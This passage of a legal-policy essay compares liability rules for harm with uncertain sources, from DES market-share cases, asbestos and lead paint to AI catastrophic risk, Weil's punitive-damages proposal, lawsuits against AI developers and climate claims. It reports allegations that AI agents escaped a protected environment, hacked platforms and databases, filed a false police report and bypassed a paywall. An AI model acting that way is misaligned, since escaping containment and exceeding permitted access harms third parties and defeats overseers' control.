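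*Brown* also makes *Murphy* harder to defend. If each company owes only its own share, Squibb would owe 10% of Murphy's damages however many other companies were sued. The plaintiff in *Brown* made a similar point, and the court replied that shifting the burden of proof is less unjust when the companies sued hold a substantial share of the market. But suing more companies doesn't make it more likely that Squibb made the pills. It seems more consistent to let a victim collect 10% of her damages from a company that sold 10% of the pills.

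The New York Court of Appeals adopted a different version of market-share liability in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), which set the rule for nearly 500 pending cases. Lawyers in California had spent years trying to work out market shares for smaller areas before settling on national figures, so New York used the national market from the start. This weakened the argument that each company's total payments would match the total harm it had caused. A company that sold 10% of the DES in the country but 20% of the DES in New York would pay for only half the harm it had caused there. The court accepted this mismatch and based liability instead on the risk that each company had created for the public at large.

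For the same reason, the court did not let a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy escape liability by proving that the plaintiff's mother took another company's pills. Judge Mollen, who dissented in part in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly and Co.*, pointed out that Upjohn sold its DES as a soft capsule with a liquid center, but the mothers in two of the cases remembered hard pills. He also noted that Rexall sold only through its own drugstores, and two of the mothers had bought their pills elsewhere. Both companies remained liable. The majority answered that letting a company escape liability merely because its pill was easy to recognize would give it a windfall.

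The windfall argument is weaker than it looks, because a company with a recognizable pill is also identified and sued more often. Suppose everyone can recognize Y's pills. The 300 women who took them sue Y in the ordinary way and collect $300 million, which is exactly the harm Y caused. If Y must also pay 30% of the losses of the other 700 women, it owes another $210 million for injuries it did not cause. Releasing Y from those 700 cases and recalculating the remaining companies' shares would be more accurate. X made five-sevenths of the pills that those women could have taken, so it would pay five-sevenths of their losses, or $500 million.

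Mollen would have released Upjohn and Rexall but held the remaining companies jointly liable for everything. Joint liability protects the victims in full, but it could make a tiny company whose tablets looked ordinary pay for the whole loss. The majority was right to reject joint liability.

Washington State's highest court had presumed in 1984 that all the defendants in a case had equal shares adding up to 100%, but it let each of them prove that its real share was smaller. Those that could not prove their shares had to cover the difference. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, how a $1 million loss would fall on X, Y and Z under several of these rules if none of them could prove that its product did not do the harm.

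| Rule | X pays | Y pays | Z pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California after *Brown*, and New York | 500 | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Scaled-up shares, which *Brown* rejected | 556 | 333 | 111 | 1,000 |
| Washington, if nobody can prove a share | 333 | 333 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Washington, if only Y and Z can prove theirs | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Washington, if all three can prove theirs | 500 | 300 | 100 | 900 |

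One clear advantage of Washington's rule is that it rewards companies for keeping good sales records. Z saves $233,000 per victim by producing them. Under the California rule, a company may gain if the figures are too poor to show how much it sold.

### Wisconsin's lead paint cases

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly Co.* (1984), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that each DES company pays according to the risk it created for the particular plaintiff. Market share is only one piece of evidence about that risk, and a company can avoid liability by proving that its product could not have caused the injury. The New York Court of Appeals called this the most refined approach but declined to follow it. Hundreds of cases were pending, and juries would have had to assess scores of companies afresh in each one and might have reached inconsistent results.

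The Wisconsin Supreme Court extended its rule to lead paint in 2005, in *Thomas v. Mallett*. Steven Thomas, a boy born in 1990, had suffered lead poisoning in old houses in Milwaukee. He sued seven companies responsible for making white lead carbonate, the main lead pigment in house paint. He also received about $324,000 in settlements with two landlords' insurers, one before the lawsuit and one during it.

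The facts were much less clear-cut than in the DES cases. Exposure to DES happened within a nine-month pregnancy, but someone could have applied the lead paint at almost any time in the seven decades after the houses were built in 1900 and 1905. The companies made the pigment in three chemical forms, and paint makers used it in varying amounts. A toxicologist testified for Thomas that the form did not affect how poisonous the pigment was. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that the case was similar enough to *Collins* for the claim to go ahead. A dissenting justice noted that no other state applied collective liability to lead paint on similar facts. Pennsylvania's highest court had refused to do so in 1997, partly because lead paints differed in their formulas, lead content and toxicity.

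About 170 lawsuits followed in Wisconsin, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint Verdict* (2021). Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment against three companies. In April 2021 a federal appeals court reversed the judgment, ruling for one company and ordering a new trial for the other two.

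Wisconsin's legislature had already passed a statute that overruled *Thomas* by name. A victim can now use the rule only when there is nobody else to sue, and must sue companies that together have at least 80% of the market. The products must be chemically and physically identical, carry no distinctive features or labels, and have been on sale in the victim's area. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to apply the statute to older claims.

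### Why most states refuse

Most American states that have considered market-share liability have rejected it. The law firm Reed Smith, which is openly hostile to the doctrine, surveyed rulings up to June 30, 2026 in *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*. It found rejections in 30 states and the District of Columbia, and no ruling in 11 states. The other nine accept some version of the doctrine or at least are listed without a rejection. States that have accepted it include California, New York, Washington, New Hampshire and Wisconsin.

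The count probably overstates courts' hostility somewhat, because some rejected the doctrine only for a particular product. Maryland's highest court refused to use it for asbestos, for example, but a federal judge predicted in 2019 that Maryland would accept a version for polluted groundwater. Still, the doctrine clearly faces resistance. Georgia has banned it by statute, and even courts in California and New York have refused to extend it to asbestos, cigarettes, high-fructose corn syrup, hydraulic hoses and robocalls.

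The usual obstacle to market-share liability is that the products are not interchangeable. A company's share of sales matches its share of the harm only if every unit is equally dangerous. If Z sold a fifth as many pills as X, but each was five times as likely to cause cancer, the two companies would cause the same amount of cancer. A market-share rule would still charge Z only a fifth as much as X. In June 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected the doctrine for ultra-processed foods because the foods differ and no plaintiff could realistically sue most of the companies that make them.

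The main success since the DES cases came in 2015, when New Hampshire's highest court allowed the state to use market shares against Exxon Mobil over MTBE, a gasoline additive that contaminated groundwater. When gasoline from several suppliers mixes before it leaks, each supplier has contributed to the spill, and its share of the mixture is a fair measure of its contribution. This is a firmer basis for dividing liability than the one in *Sindell*, where each woman's injury might have come from a single company's pills. Greenhouse gases also mix, which is one reason climate plaintiffs point to each company's share of emissions.

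### An attack with an unidentified AI model

The closest AI equivalent of a DES case would be an attack that used one of several similar models. Suppose someone shuts down a power grid with software that an AI model wrote. Several developers offer models that could have written it, and investigators cannot tell which one the attacker used.

Two models that are equally good at writing such software may not be equally dangerous, because their developers train them differently and add different safeguards. Suppose that X, Y and Z now run AI models with 50%, 30% and 10% of all use, and that attackers choose among models in the same proportions. X's and Y's models help with one in every 1,000 dangerous requests, but Z's helps with 20 in every 1,000. Out of 100,000 such requests, X's model would help with 50, Y's with 30 and Z's with 200. Z's model would give 71% of the three models' help, but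 Z would pay 10% of the damages. The real gap would probably be larger, because attackers would learn to prefer Z's model.

A rule like Wisconsin's could take account of these differences. Investigators may even have better evidence than in the drug cases, because they can give each model the same request many times and count how often it helps, provided that the developer has kept the version in use at the time. The closest thing to an identical product would be a single open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that several cloud companies run for customers. The developer would then be known, and the only doubt would be which company ran the model.

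The bigger difference is that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what each customer asks and what the model produces, whereas a drug company could not know who took its pills. If investigators have the attack software, each developer could search its logs for it. Courts would then often not need to divide liability by market share, because they could identify the source from the logs.

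Logs will not always identify whose product did the harm. A developer may have deleted them to protect its customers' privacy. An attacker could split the work into harmless-looking pieces, rewrite the output, or run an open-weight model on a private computer where no company keeps a log.

When logs should exist but don't, another California precedent fits better than *Sindell*. In 1970 the state's highest court considered the case of a father and son who had drowned in a hotel pool without witnesses. The hotel had not provided the lifeguard required by law, who would also have been a witness. The court made the hotel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. By the same reasoning, if the law required AI developers to keep logs and one of them failed to, that developer should have to prove that its model was not involved. Washington's rule on sales records similarly resolves doubt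 against the company that lacks the evidence.

Frontier AI developers are also far fewer than the makers of DES were, so a victim might be able to sue every developer whose model could have been used, as Summers sued everyone who could have shot him. But the rule in *Summers* applies only if every defendant was careless toward the victim. In another California case, a fencer injured by a defective saber could not tell which of two companies had made it, and lost because only one of them was believed to have made a defective saber. If four of five developers had reasonable safeguards and one did not, the four careful ones should not have to pay merely because nobody knows which model the attacker used.

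The blasting-cap theory seems an even closer fit, because it suits a handful of companies that work together on safety. But it has little legal authority. The judge who proposed it later sent the children's claims to other courts, where several of the claims failed on unrelated grounds. The theory could also discourage developers from setting safety standards together, if doing so made each liable for the others' accidents.

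### One catastrophe instead of many victims

*Sindell* depends on averaging over many separate injuries. If a single attack causes a $100 billion loss, X pays $50 billion, Y pays $30 billion and Z pays $10 billion, although the attacker used only one model. There may never be a second attack to even out the errors. A power failure may have millions of victims, but adding up their cases does not even out the errors either, because the same event harmed them all. Richardson's objection then applies in full, because most of the companies that pay will never have caused any such harm.

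Before any harm occurs, each company can still expect averaging to make it pay in proportion to its share of the risk, provided that market shares reflect the risk. That might at least make companies more careful.

In the earlier example, five companies each have $20 billion and run an independent 1% yearly risk of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. When courts can identify the responsible company, each expects to pay only $200 million a year. If nobody can identify it and a court divides liability by market share, and the shares are equal, each company pays $20 billion and the victims recover the full $100 billion. Each company now expects to pay almost $1 billion a year. But a company that eliminated its own risk would save only about $200 million of that, because it would still pay a fifth of the loss whenever another company's model caused a catastrophe. Dividing liability this way therefore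 gives victims five times as much without giving any company more reason to be careful.

The result changes if a company can escape liability by proving that its model was not involved, as in California. A company with a safe model and good logs could then avoid nearly the whole $1 billion. New York does not allow this defense. That did little damage to incentives in the DES cases, because the sales had ended years before. Applying New York's rule to AI developers would be a serious mistake, because they are still deciding how much to spend on safeguards and records.

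New York's reasoning nevertheless works better than California's for a single catastrophe. Companies pay for the risk they created for the public, so their payments do not have to match the harm each one caused. But a company also creates that risk in years when nothing goes wrong, and under *Hymowitz* it pays only after someone has been hurt. Britain's highest court also tied liability to risk in two asbestos cases, *Fairchild* and *Barker*.

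## Can the law hold a party to account for risk rather than harm?

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that nearly always comes from breathing in asbestos and usually appears decades later. The risk rises with the amount of asbestos, but a single fiber may be enough to start the disease, and further exposure does not make it worse. A worker who develops mesothelioma after breathing asbestos dust at several workplaces therefore has an indivisible disease and cannot find out which employer's dust caused it.

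Thomas Fox worked on pipe insulation for up to two years in the 1950s, and a witness remembered him covered in dust from head to foot. He then worked at the Liverpool docks until 1989, where he also handled asbestos. He died of mesothelioma in 1996, aged 63. The insulation company did not dispute that it had been careless, but his widow lost her case in the lower courts because the fatal fibers might have come from the docks.

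In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in favour of three mesothelioma claimants. It decided that they only had to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought it worse to leave the victim with nothing. He added that under the ordinary test of causation, an employer could protect itself from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already heavily exposed to asbestos.

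The exception is narrow. In a 1988 case, a premature baby had gone blind, and a hospital's careless use of oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords refused to treat the added risk as proof of causation, and its judges approved that result in 2002. The court later explained that the exception applies only if the possible causes work in the same way. It can therefore cover asbestos from two factories, but not asbestos and cigarettes. So the exception would probably not help the victims of a blackout that either an AI system or a storm could have caused.

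### What one employer owes

In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide how much each employer should pay, a question it had not yet settled. Mr. Barker had breathed asbestos for six weeks in 1958 at a company that later became insolvent, for about six months in 1962 at a company later called Corus, and for short periods between 1968 and 1975 while self-employed. The lower courts had ordered Corus to pay 80% of the damages, deducting 20% because he had failed to protect himself. In a second appeal, two insolvent employers accounted for 83% of another worker's exposure.

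With one dissent, the judges held each employer liable only for its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, then the risk is the damage it should pay for. A risk is easy to divide between two employers even though a cancer is indivisible, just as people with different numbers of raffle tickets have different chances of winning. He also thought joint liability was fair only to defendants who had actually caused the harm. Courts could usually measure each share by length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos.

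Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, restoring joint and several liability after a major public outcry, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Compensation Act 2006*. Under section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, an employer that has paid the full damages can claim contributions from the others, normally based on how long each exposed the victim.

Suppose a worker breathed asbestos dust for 40 years, the damages are £200,000, and only one employer is still solvent. The table shows what that employer owes if it was responsible for 10 or 30 of those years, assuming every year carried the same risk.

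| Rule | Responsible for 10 of 40 years | Responsible for 30 of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (more likely than not) | £0 | £200,000 |
| *Barker* (share of the risk) | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| Compensation Act (whole loss) | £200,000 | £200,000 |

The first row raises a puzzle that Lord Phillips described in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). If a court can work out that an employer was 25% likely to have caused the disease, why not apply the ordinary test and clear that employer? One answer is that if four careless employers each exposed the worker for 10 years, all four would go free, although at least one of them must have caused the disease.

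In *Sienkiewicz*, a factory owner had to pay full damages under the Act even though the factory was responsible for only about 15% of Enid Costello's total risk of mesothelioma. Small amounts of asbestos in ordinary air gave her a risk of 24 in a million, and light exposure at the factory where she had worked raised it to about 28.4 in a million. Lord Phillips called the Act's consequences "draconian" for an employer with a small share, but said that Parliament had wanted this.

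Parliament's choice is easy to defend when people are dying of a disease their employers should have prevented, especially when most of those employers no longer exist. The *Mesothelioma Act 2014* later provided payments for people who had no employer or insurer left to sue. But Parliament's choice also means that what a company pays no longer matches the risk it created. As with New York's DES rule, this would damage incentives more in an industry that is still active. The share-of-risk rule still applies outside mesothelioma. In a 2016 lung cancer case, the Court of Appeal upheld an award that made each employer pay in proportion to the risk it contributed.

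Even under *Barker*, where the amount an employer pays depends on the risk it created, nobody can claim until they have the disease.

### Rosenberg's case for proportional liability

Asbestos causes almost all mesothelioma, but most toxic substances cause diseases that people also get for other reasons. Suppose a town would have 800 cases of a cancer without a chemical factory, and has 1,000 with it. The factory has caused 200 cases, but there is only a 20% chance that it caused any particular patient's cancer. No patient can win under the ordinary test, so the factory pays nothing. If it had caused 900 extra cases, the chance for each patient would be 53%, and the factory would have to pay for all 1,700.

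Both results are wrong. In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg (1984) argued that the ordinary test undermines the two main purposes of tort law, deterring careless conduct and compensating its victims. Suing case by case is also so expensive that lawyers may not take the claims. Rosenberg proposed proportional liability, under which a company pays for the share of injuries its product caused, and wanted courts to hear the claims together.

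If each cancer costs $1 million, the factory would pay every patient $200,000, for a total of $200 million, which equals the harm it caused. It would then have a financial reason to install a $150 million filter that prevented those 200 cases, whereas under the ordinary test it would save money by not installing it.

Rosenberg (1996), in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, considered claims based on exposure to risk, whether or not harm follows. Suppose a company carelessly exposes 10,000 people to a chemical that gives each of them a 2% risk of a $1 million illness. About 200 people will become ill, perhaps 20 years later. Under a risk-based claim, the company would pay the expected loss now, $20,000 per person or $200 million in total, while it still has the money. Few people would sue on their own for $20,000, which is one practical reason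 to combine the claims.

Under the same approach, each of the five companies with $20 billion would owe $1 billion every year for its 1% risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, even in years without a catastrophe. It could afford that amount, whereas it would expect to pay only $200 million a year if it were liable only after causing harm. Nobody would have to work out whose product caused a catastrophe, because each company would pay for its own risk. But somebody would have to know that the risk was 1%. A court can estimate a chemical's risk by counting cases of illness, while there are no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

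### Has anyone been wronged yet?

The main objection in principle rests on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to correct a wrong that one person has done to another. On the traditional view, there is nothing to correct until someone suffers harm. A speeding driver who misses a pedestrian has behaved badly but owes the pedestrian no money. In 1932 the British judge Lord Macmillan wrote that the law "takes no cognizance of carelessness in the abstract".

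In the chemical example, compensating everyone for the risk would give $196 million to the 9,800 people who stayed healthy, while the 200 who became ill would each receive $20,000 for a $1 million loss. In 2005, the House of Lords refused to allow even a limited form of compensation for risk. A doctor had wrongly told a patient that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of long-term survival. A majority rejected the claim because the patient could not prove that the delay had probably changed the outcome.

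One reply accepts corrective justice but holds that the wrong occurs before any harm does. If a company's basic duty is to avoid careless conduct, and not merely to pay for the results, it breaks that duty when it carelessly exposes people to the chemical. Paying for the risk, or obeying an order to stop, could then correct the wrong. This argument works better for careless companies than for those that took every reasonable precaution.

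Rosenberg replies that deterrence is the strongest reason to allow such claims. If a company can expect to be bankrupt or impossible to identify by the time people become ill, a rule that allows claims only after harm occurs gives it little reason to be careful.

The objection seems right about who should receive the money but much weaker about who should pay it. A court could put the $200 million into a fund for the people who eventually become ill, so that most of it doesn't go to healthy people. Requiring harm before anyone can sue is also a much bigger problem for a catastrophe than for an ordinary accident, because afterwards there may be nobody left to sue, or no working court to hear the case.

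### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk while still requiring that someone be harmed. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts would instead wait for a smaller accident whose victims can sue, then charge the company for the much larger disaster it risked. They would do this through punitive damages, which are added to compensation and normally punish malicious or reckless conduct.

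The calculation has two steps. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Daniel Filan mentioned that US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that price, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. Suppose that releasing an AI model creates a one-in-a-million chance of this loss. The expected loss is:

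$80 quadrillion × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

Now suppose that the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The company will be in court only one time in ten, so the punitive damages have to be ten times the expected loss:

$80 billion ÷ 0.10 = $800 billion

A company that knew this in advance would expect to pay $80 billion, the full cost of the risk. It would therefore have a reason to delay the release until it could make the model safer.

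Weil would combine these damages with two other measures, according to Harvard (2026). AI companies would be strictly liable for the harm they cause, and they would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A regulator has to know which precautions would make a model safe, and Weil doubts that anyone knows this yet. Liability leaves companies to work out the precautions, since they have most of the expertise. That is an advantage only if courts can set damages at roughly the right level.

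Existing American law would not allow most of this. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be acceptable. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, an $800 billion award would be 80,000 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the necessary changes, but a statute cannot simply override a constitutional limit.

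The size of each award depends on how common the smaller accidents are. If a company could expect 1,000 of them, the punitive damages for each would be only $80 million, which a large company could pay. Courts would then have to coordinate, because if 1,000 juries each charged the company for the entire risk, it would pay 1,000 times too much.

### Two probabilities that nobody can measure

If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $800 billion to $8 trillion. At one in 100 million, it would fall to $8 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. The jury would have to estimate only the risk that this company should have seen when it released this model, not the chance that AI in general will destroy humanity. How the accident happened would be evidence of that risk. This narrows the question, but experts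 could still easily disagree by a factor of 100.

The 10% figure matters just as much. After an accident, people tend to think it was always likely. A jury that put the chance at 50% would divide by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the award would fall to $160 billion. Hindsight could therefore make the damages too low, even if it also made jurors more worried about extinction.

Weil replies that juries do not need to be accurate in every case. As long as they are not biased in one direction, companies will expect to pay about the right amount. But a company can't pay more than it has. An award of a tenth of the correct sum saves the company money, while an award of ten times the correct sum may not increase what it pays, because the correct award would already have bankrupted it. In that case the errors do not cancel out, and companies pay too little on average.

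### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

A company could also reduce its expected payments without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose it finds a cheap way to cut the chance of the smaller accident from 10% to 1%, while the chance of extinction stays at one in a million. If juries keep awarding $800 billion, the company's expected payment falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. If they recalculate, the award rises to $8 trillion, more than any company could pay. In either case, the company gains a lot by preventing smaller accidents that could have warned people of the larger risk.

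Weil recognizes this danger and would make the punitive damages depend partly on whether the precautions that prevent the smaller accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a model breaks into a website. If the company could have prevented this only by making the model follow instructions more reliably, the damages should be high, because the same improvement might prevent something much worse. If blocking one web address would have been enough, they should be low.

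This is a sensible answer, though it gives the jury a third quantity to estimate. It also does nothing about disasters that come without warning, and Weil concedes that the proposal would work poorly if companies expect few smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Mandatory insurance might help in that case, because a company would have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe enough before releasing it.

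### Splitting the punitive damages

When several companies contribute to one AI product, Weil would let victims sue every company that is liable, with liability joint or several depending on the state. This covers a company that trains a model and another that adapts it, but not rivals whose separate products add to the same danger.

If the rival developers' risks are independent, there is no shared responsibility to divide. Each developer has a one-in-a-million risk of causing an accident and pays for the harm if it does. Developers that never have an accident pay nothing, but all of them face the same expected cost when they release their models.

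A risk that exists only because of several developers' combined actions is a harder case. Suppose two companies' models could together cause a catastrophe that neither could cause alone, and the expected loss is again $80 billion. Either company could remove the whole risk by withdrawing its model. If each expects to pay the full $80 billion, the two together are charged twice the expected loss. If each expects to pay half, a company that could remove the risk for $50 billion would save only $40 billion by doing so, and would leave it in place. Weil's proposal does not settle which rule a court should choose, or whether a developer that has had no accident should pay anything when a rival's accident reveals the danger.

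### Asking a court to stop five companies

A court can order a company to stop creating a risk before the risk causes harm. This order, called an injunction, does not require the court to put a price on the risk or divide damages among the parties.

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a consumer group that announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

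In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs make some of the same allegations against all five companies. They allege that none of the companies fully understands its models, can reliably control them or has a realistic plan to prevent further harm, and that the companies know this and continue anyway.

The evidence differs for each company. The complaint's introduction describes three incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, hundreds of them escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. Others tried to break into a university's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts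 in Georgia.

For Google, Meta and SpaceX, the introduction relies on warnings from the companies or their leaders. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of AI's potential for "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta more mildly mentioned "safety concerns" and the need for humanity to keep control. The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the kind of risk Weil's damages are meant to address.

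California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing five AI companies argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of its rights. They want the court to bar all five from further developing their most advanced models. No ruling had been reported by early December, when the case was three weeks old.

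With an injunction, the court would not have to divide damages. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that each company did something wrong, and an accident at OpenAI would not count as wrongdoing by Meta. If the court had enough evidence to stop only two of the five companies in the running example, the yearly risk from the other three would still be 3%, assuming they did not take more risks to win the customers of the two that stopped.

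The plaintiffs' better argument is probably that developing a model nobody can control is itself an unfair practice or a nuisance. That argument applies to all five companies, so the plaintiffs would not need to show a separate accident for each one. The court would still have to decide whether each company's risk is unreasonable by itself or only when added to the others.

Lawsuits against one company have a different weakness, which is that a court order would bind only that company. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had meanwhile paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Its spokesperson said that policies should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". This argument is convenient for a defendant, but it is correct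 that stopping one of the five companies would leave most of the total risk in place.

A court might prefer to let companies continue if they meet a safety condition. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October have asked for such an order, which would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. But a condition set for each company separately would not limit the total risk, which is also the flaw in the 2% rule for the five companies. Plaintiffs have already brought public nuisance claims over climate change, a danger with far more contributors.

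## Has the law managed to divide responsibility for climate change?

Billions of people have contributed to climate change, mostly by doing things that were legal, and hardly any flood or heatwave depended on one company's emissions. This resembles the example of the 20 people pushing the bus, but with far more people. To make a company pay for a particular loss, a claimant must work out how much the company emitted and how much of the loss came from warming, then persuade a court that a small contributor should pay at all.

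### Counting each producer's tonnes

Several companies and people usually contribute to each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. One company pumps the oil, another refines it, and a driver burns the fuel. Researchers who study corporate responsibility often assign the whole tonne to the company that extracted the fuel. There are relatively few such companies, and many have published production figures for decades.

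*Tracing Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide and Methane Emissions to Fossil Fuel and Cement Producers* (Heede, 2014) estimates the emissions traceable to 90 producers. Heede multiplied each company's yearly output by the carbon in the fuel, subtracted the part that became plastics, asphalt and other unburned products, and added the gas it flared or leaked. The 90 producers accounted for 63% of the world's industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane between 1751 and 2010. The German energy company RWE accounted for 0.47%, or about 6.8 billion of 1,450 billion tonnes.

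Oil companies object that their customers chose to burn the fuel and benefited from it. That is true, and assigning all of a fuel's emissions to its producer is partly a matter of convenience. If the law assigned them to whoever burned the fuel, an oil company would be responsible only for emissions from its own operations, and most of the responsibility would fall on people whom nobody could realistically sue. The objection is weaker for a company like RWE, which burned large amounts of coal in its own power stations.

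### Linking the tonnes to a loss

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere and stays there for a very long time, so the warming it causes is roughly proportional to the total that everyone has ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. By that estimate, RWE's 6.8 billion tonnes have added about 0.003°C.

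Connecting the warming to a particular event is harder. Scientists use climate models to compare the chance of the event in today's climate, p₁, with its chance in a climate without human emissions, p₀. The part of today's risk that comes from warming is:

1 − p₀/p₁

Suppose a flood has a 3% chance each year now and would have had a 1% chance without warming, so two-thirds of the risk comes from warming. If the flood does $900 million of damage, a court could attribute $600 million to warming and order a company that produced 0.5% of all emissions to pay $3 million. This is proportional liability, as in the chemical factory example.

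Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability*, linked individual companies' emissions to economic losses. They ran a simple climate model with all emissions, then without one company's. They translated the difference in global temperature into changes in the hottest five days of the year in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate each region's lost income. Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. For all 111 companies in the study, the central estimate was about $28 trillion.

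The highest figure for Chevron is more than four times the lowest, mainly because the climate's response and the economic effects of heat are much less certain than the tonnes emitted. The study also doesn't subtract the fuel's benefits to people, which a court might or might not consider relevant.

Calculating each company's share of the damage by removing one company at a time can also produce shares that add up to more than 100%. Suppose ten equal companies caused all the warming, and the damage grows with the square of the warming. Without one of them, warming would be 90% as large and damage 81% as large, so that company appears responsible for 19% of the damage. The same is true of the other nine, so the ten shares add up to 190%. Charging each company in proportion to the tonnes it emitted makes the shares add up to 100%, but a company may then pay for less damage than its absence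 would have prevented.

### A Peruvian house and a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melted. Ice or rock falling into the lake could flood the city. In 2015 Lliuya sued RWE in Germany, asking it to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, the share that Heede had calculated. The protection would have cost about $4 million, so the claim came to roughly €17,000.

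Lliuya relied on a rule of German property law that people normally use against their neighbors. It lets an owner demand that somebody end or prevent an interference with the property. The rule is unusually well suited to a risk because the owner does not have to prove carelessness or wait for the damage to happen. But the first court dismissed the claim in 2016 because it found no clear chain of causes from RWE to the lake when so many others had also emitted greenhouse gases.

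The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected that reasoning in its appeal decision of May 28, 2025. It held that a large emitter can in principle be liable to pay for protection in proportion to its share of emissions. It also found that the distance between Germany and Peru made no difference, and that RWE's German operating permits did not oblige a Peruvian homeowner to tolerate the danger.

Lliuya still lost, because the danger to his house was not serious enough under German law. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. The court did not allow a further appeal.

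The ruling is encouraging for future claimants, but less so than it may appear. The court did not need its view on large emitters' liability to dismiss the case, so other courts can treat that part as persuasive rather than binding. Because the court found the danger too small, it never took evidence on whether RWE's emissions had contributed to it, which would have been the hardest part to prove. Deciding the €17,000 claim also took almost ten years and included a visit by the judges to Peru.

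A risk of 1% over 30 years is also much smaller than a risk of 1% a year. One of the five AI companies in the running example would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe over the same 30 years, and the damage would be far worse than shallow water around a house.

### Sending the bill by statute

Vermont and New York tried to avoid lawsuits like Lliuya's by passing laws that charge fossil fuel companies directly. Vermont passed its law first, in 2024, after severe floods the previous summer, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026). Both states borrowed the idea from the federal Superfund law. They charge companies responsible for more than one billion tonnes of emissions over a fixed period, whether or not the companies were careless, and spend the money on projects such as better drains.

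Vermont's act covers emissions from 1995 to 2024 and has the state treasurer estimate how much they cost the state. New York's act covers emissions from 2000 to 2024 and sets the total charge at $75 billion over 25 years. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York describes it in *West Virginia v. James*, New York's act counts the emissions from all the fossil fuel a company extracted and all the crude oil it refined, anywhere in the world. It exempts companies with too little connection to New York for the state to charge them under the US Constitution.

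Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company that pumped 260,000 barrels a day for 25 years would barely pass the threshold. If all the companies above the threshold were responsible for 400 billion tonnes in total, a company with 8 billion tonnes would have 2% of the emissions and owe $1.5 billion, or $60 million a year for 25 years. That is only about 19 cents a tonne, because the charge covers just one state's costs.

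The main advantage of the statute over a lawsuit is that the state would only have to count the tonnes of emissions attributable to each company, without linking any company to any flood. The legislature found that these emissions could be counted "with great accuracy".

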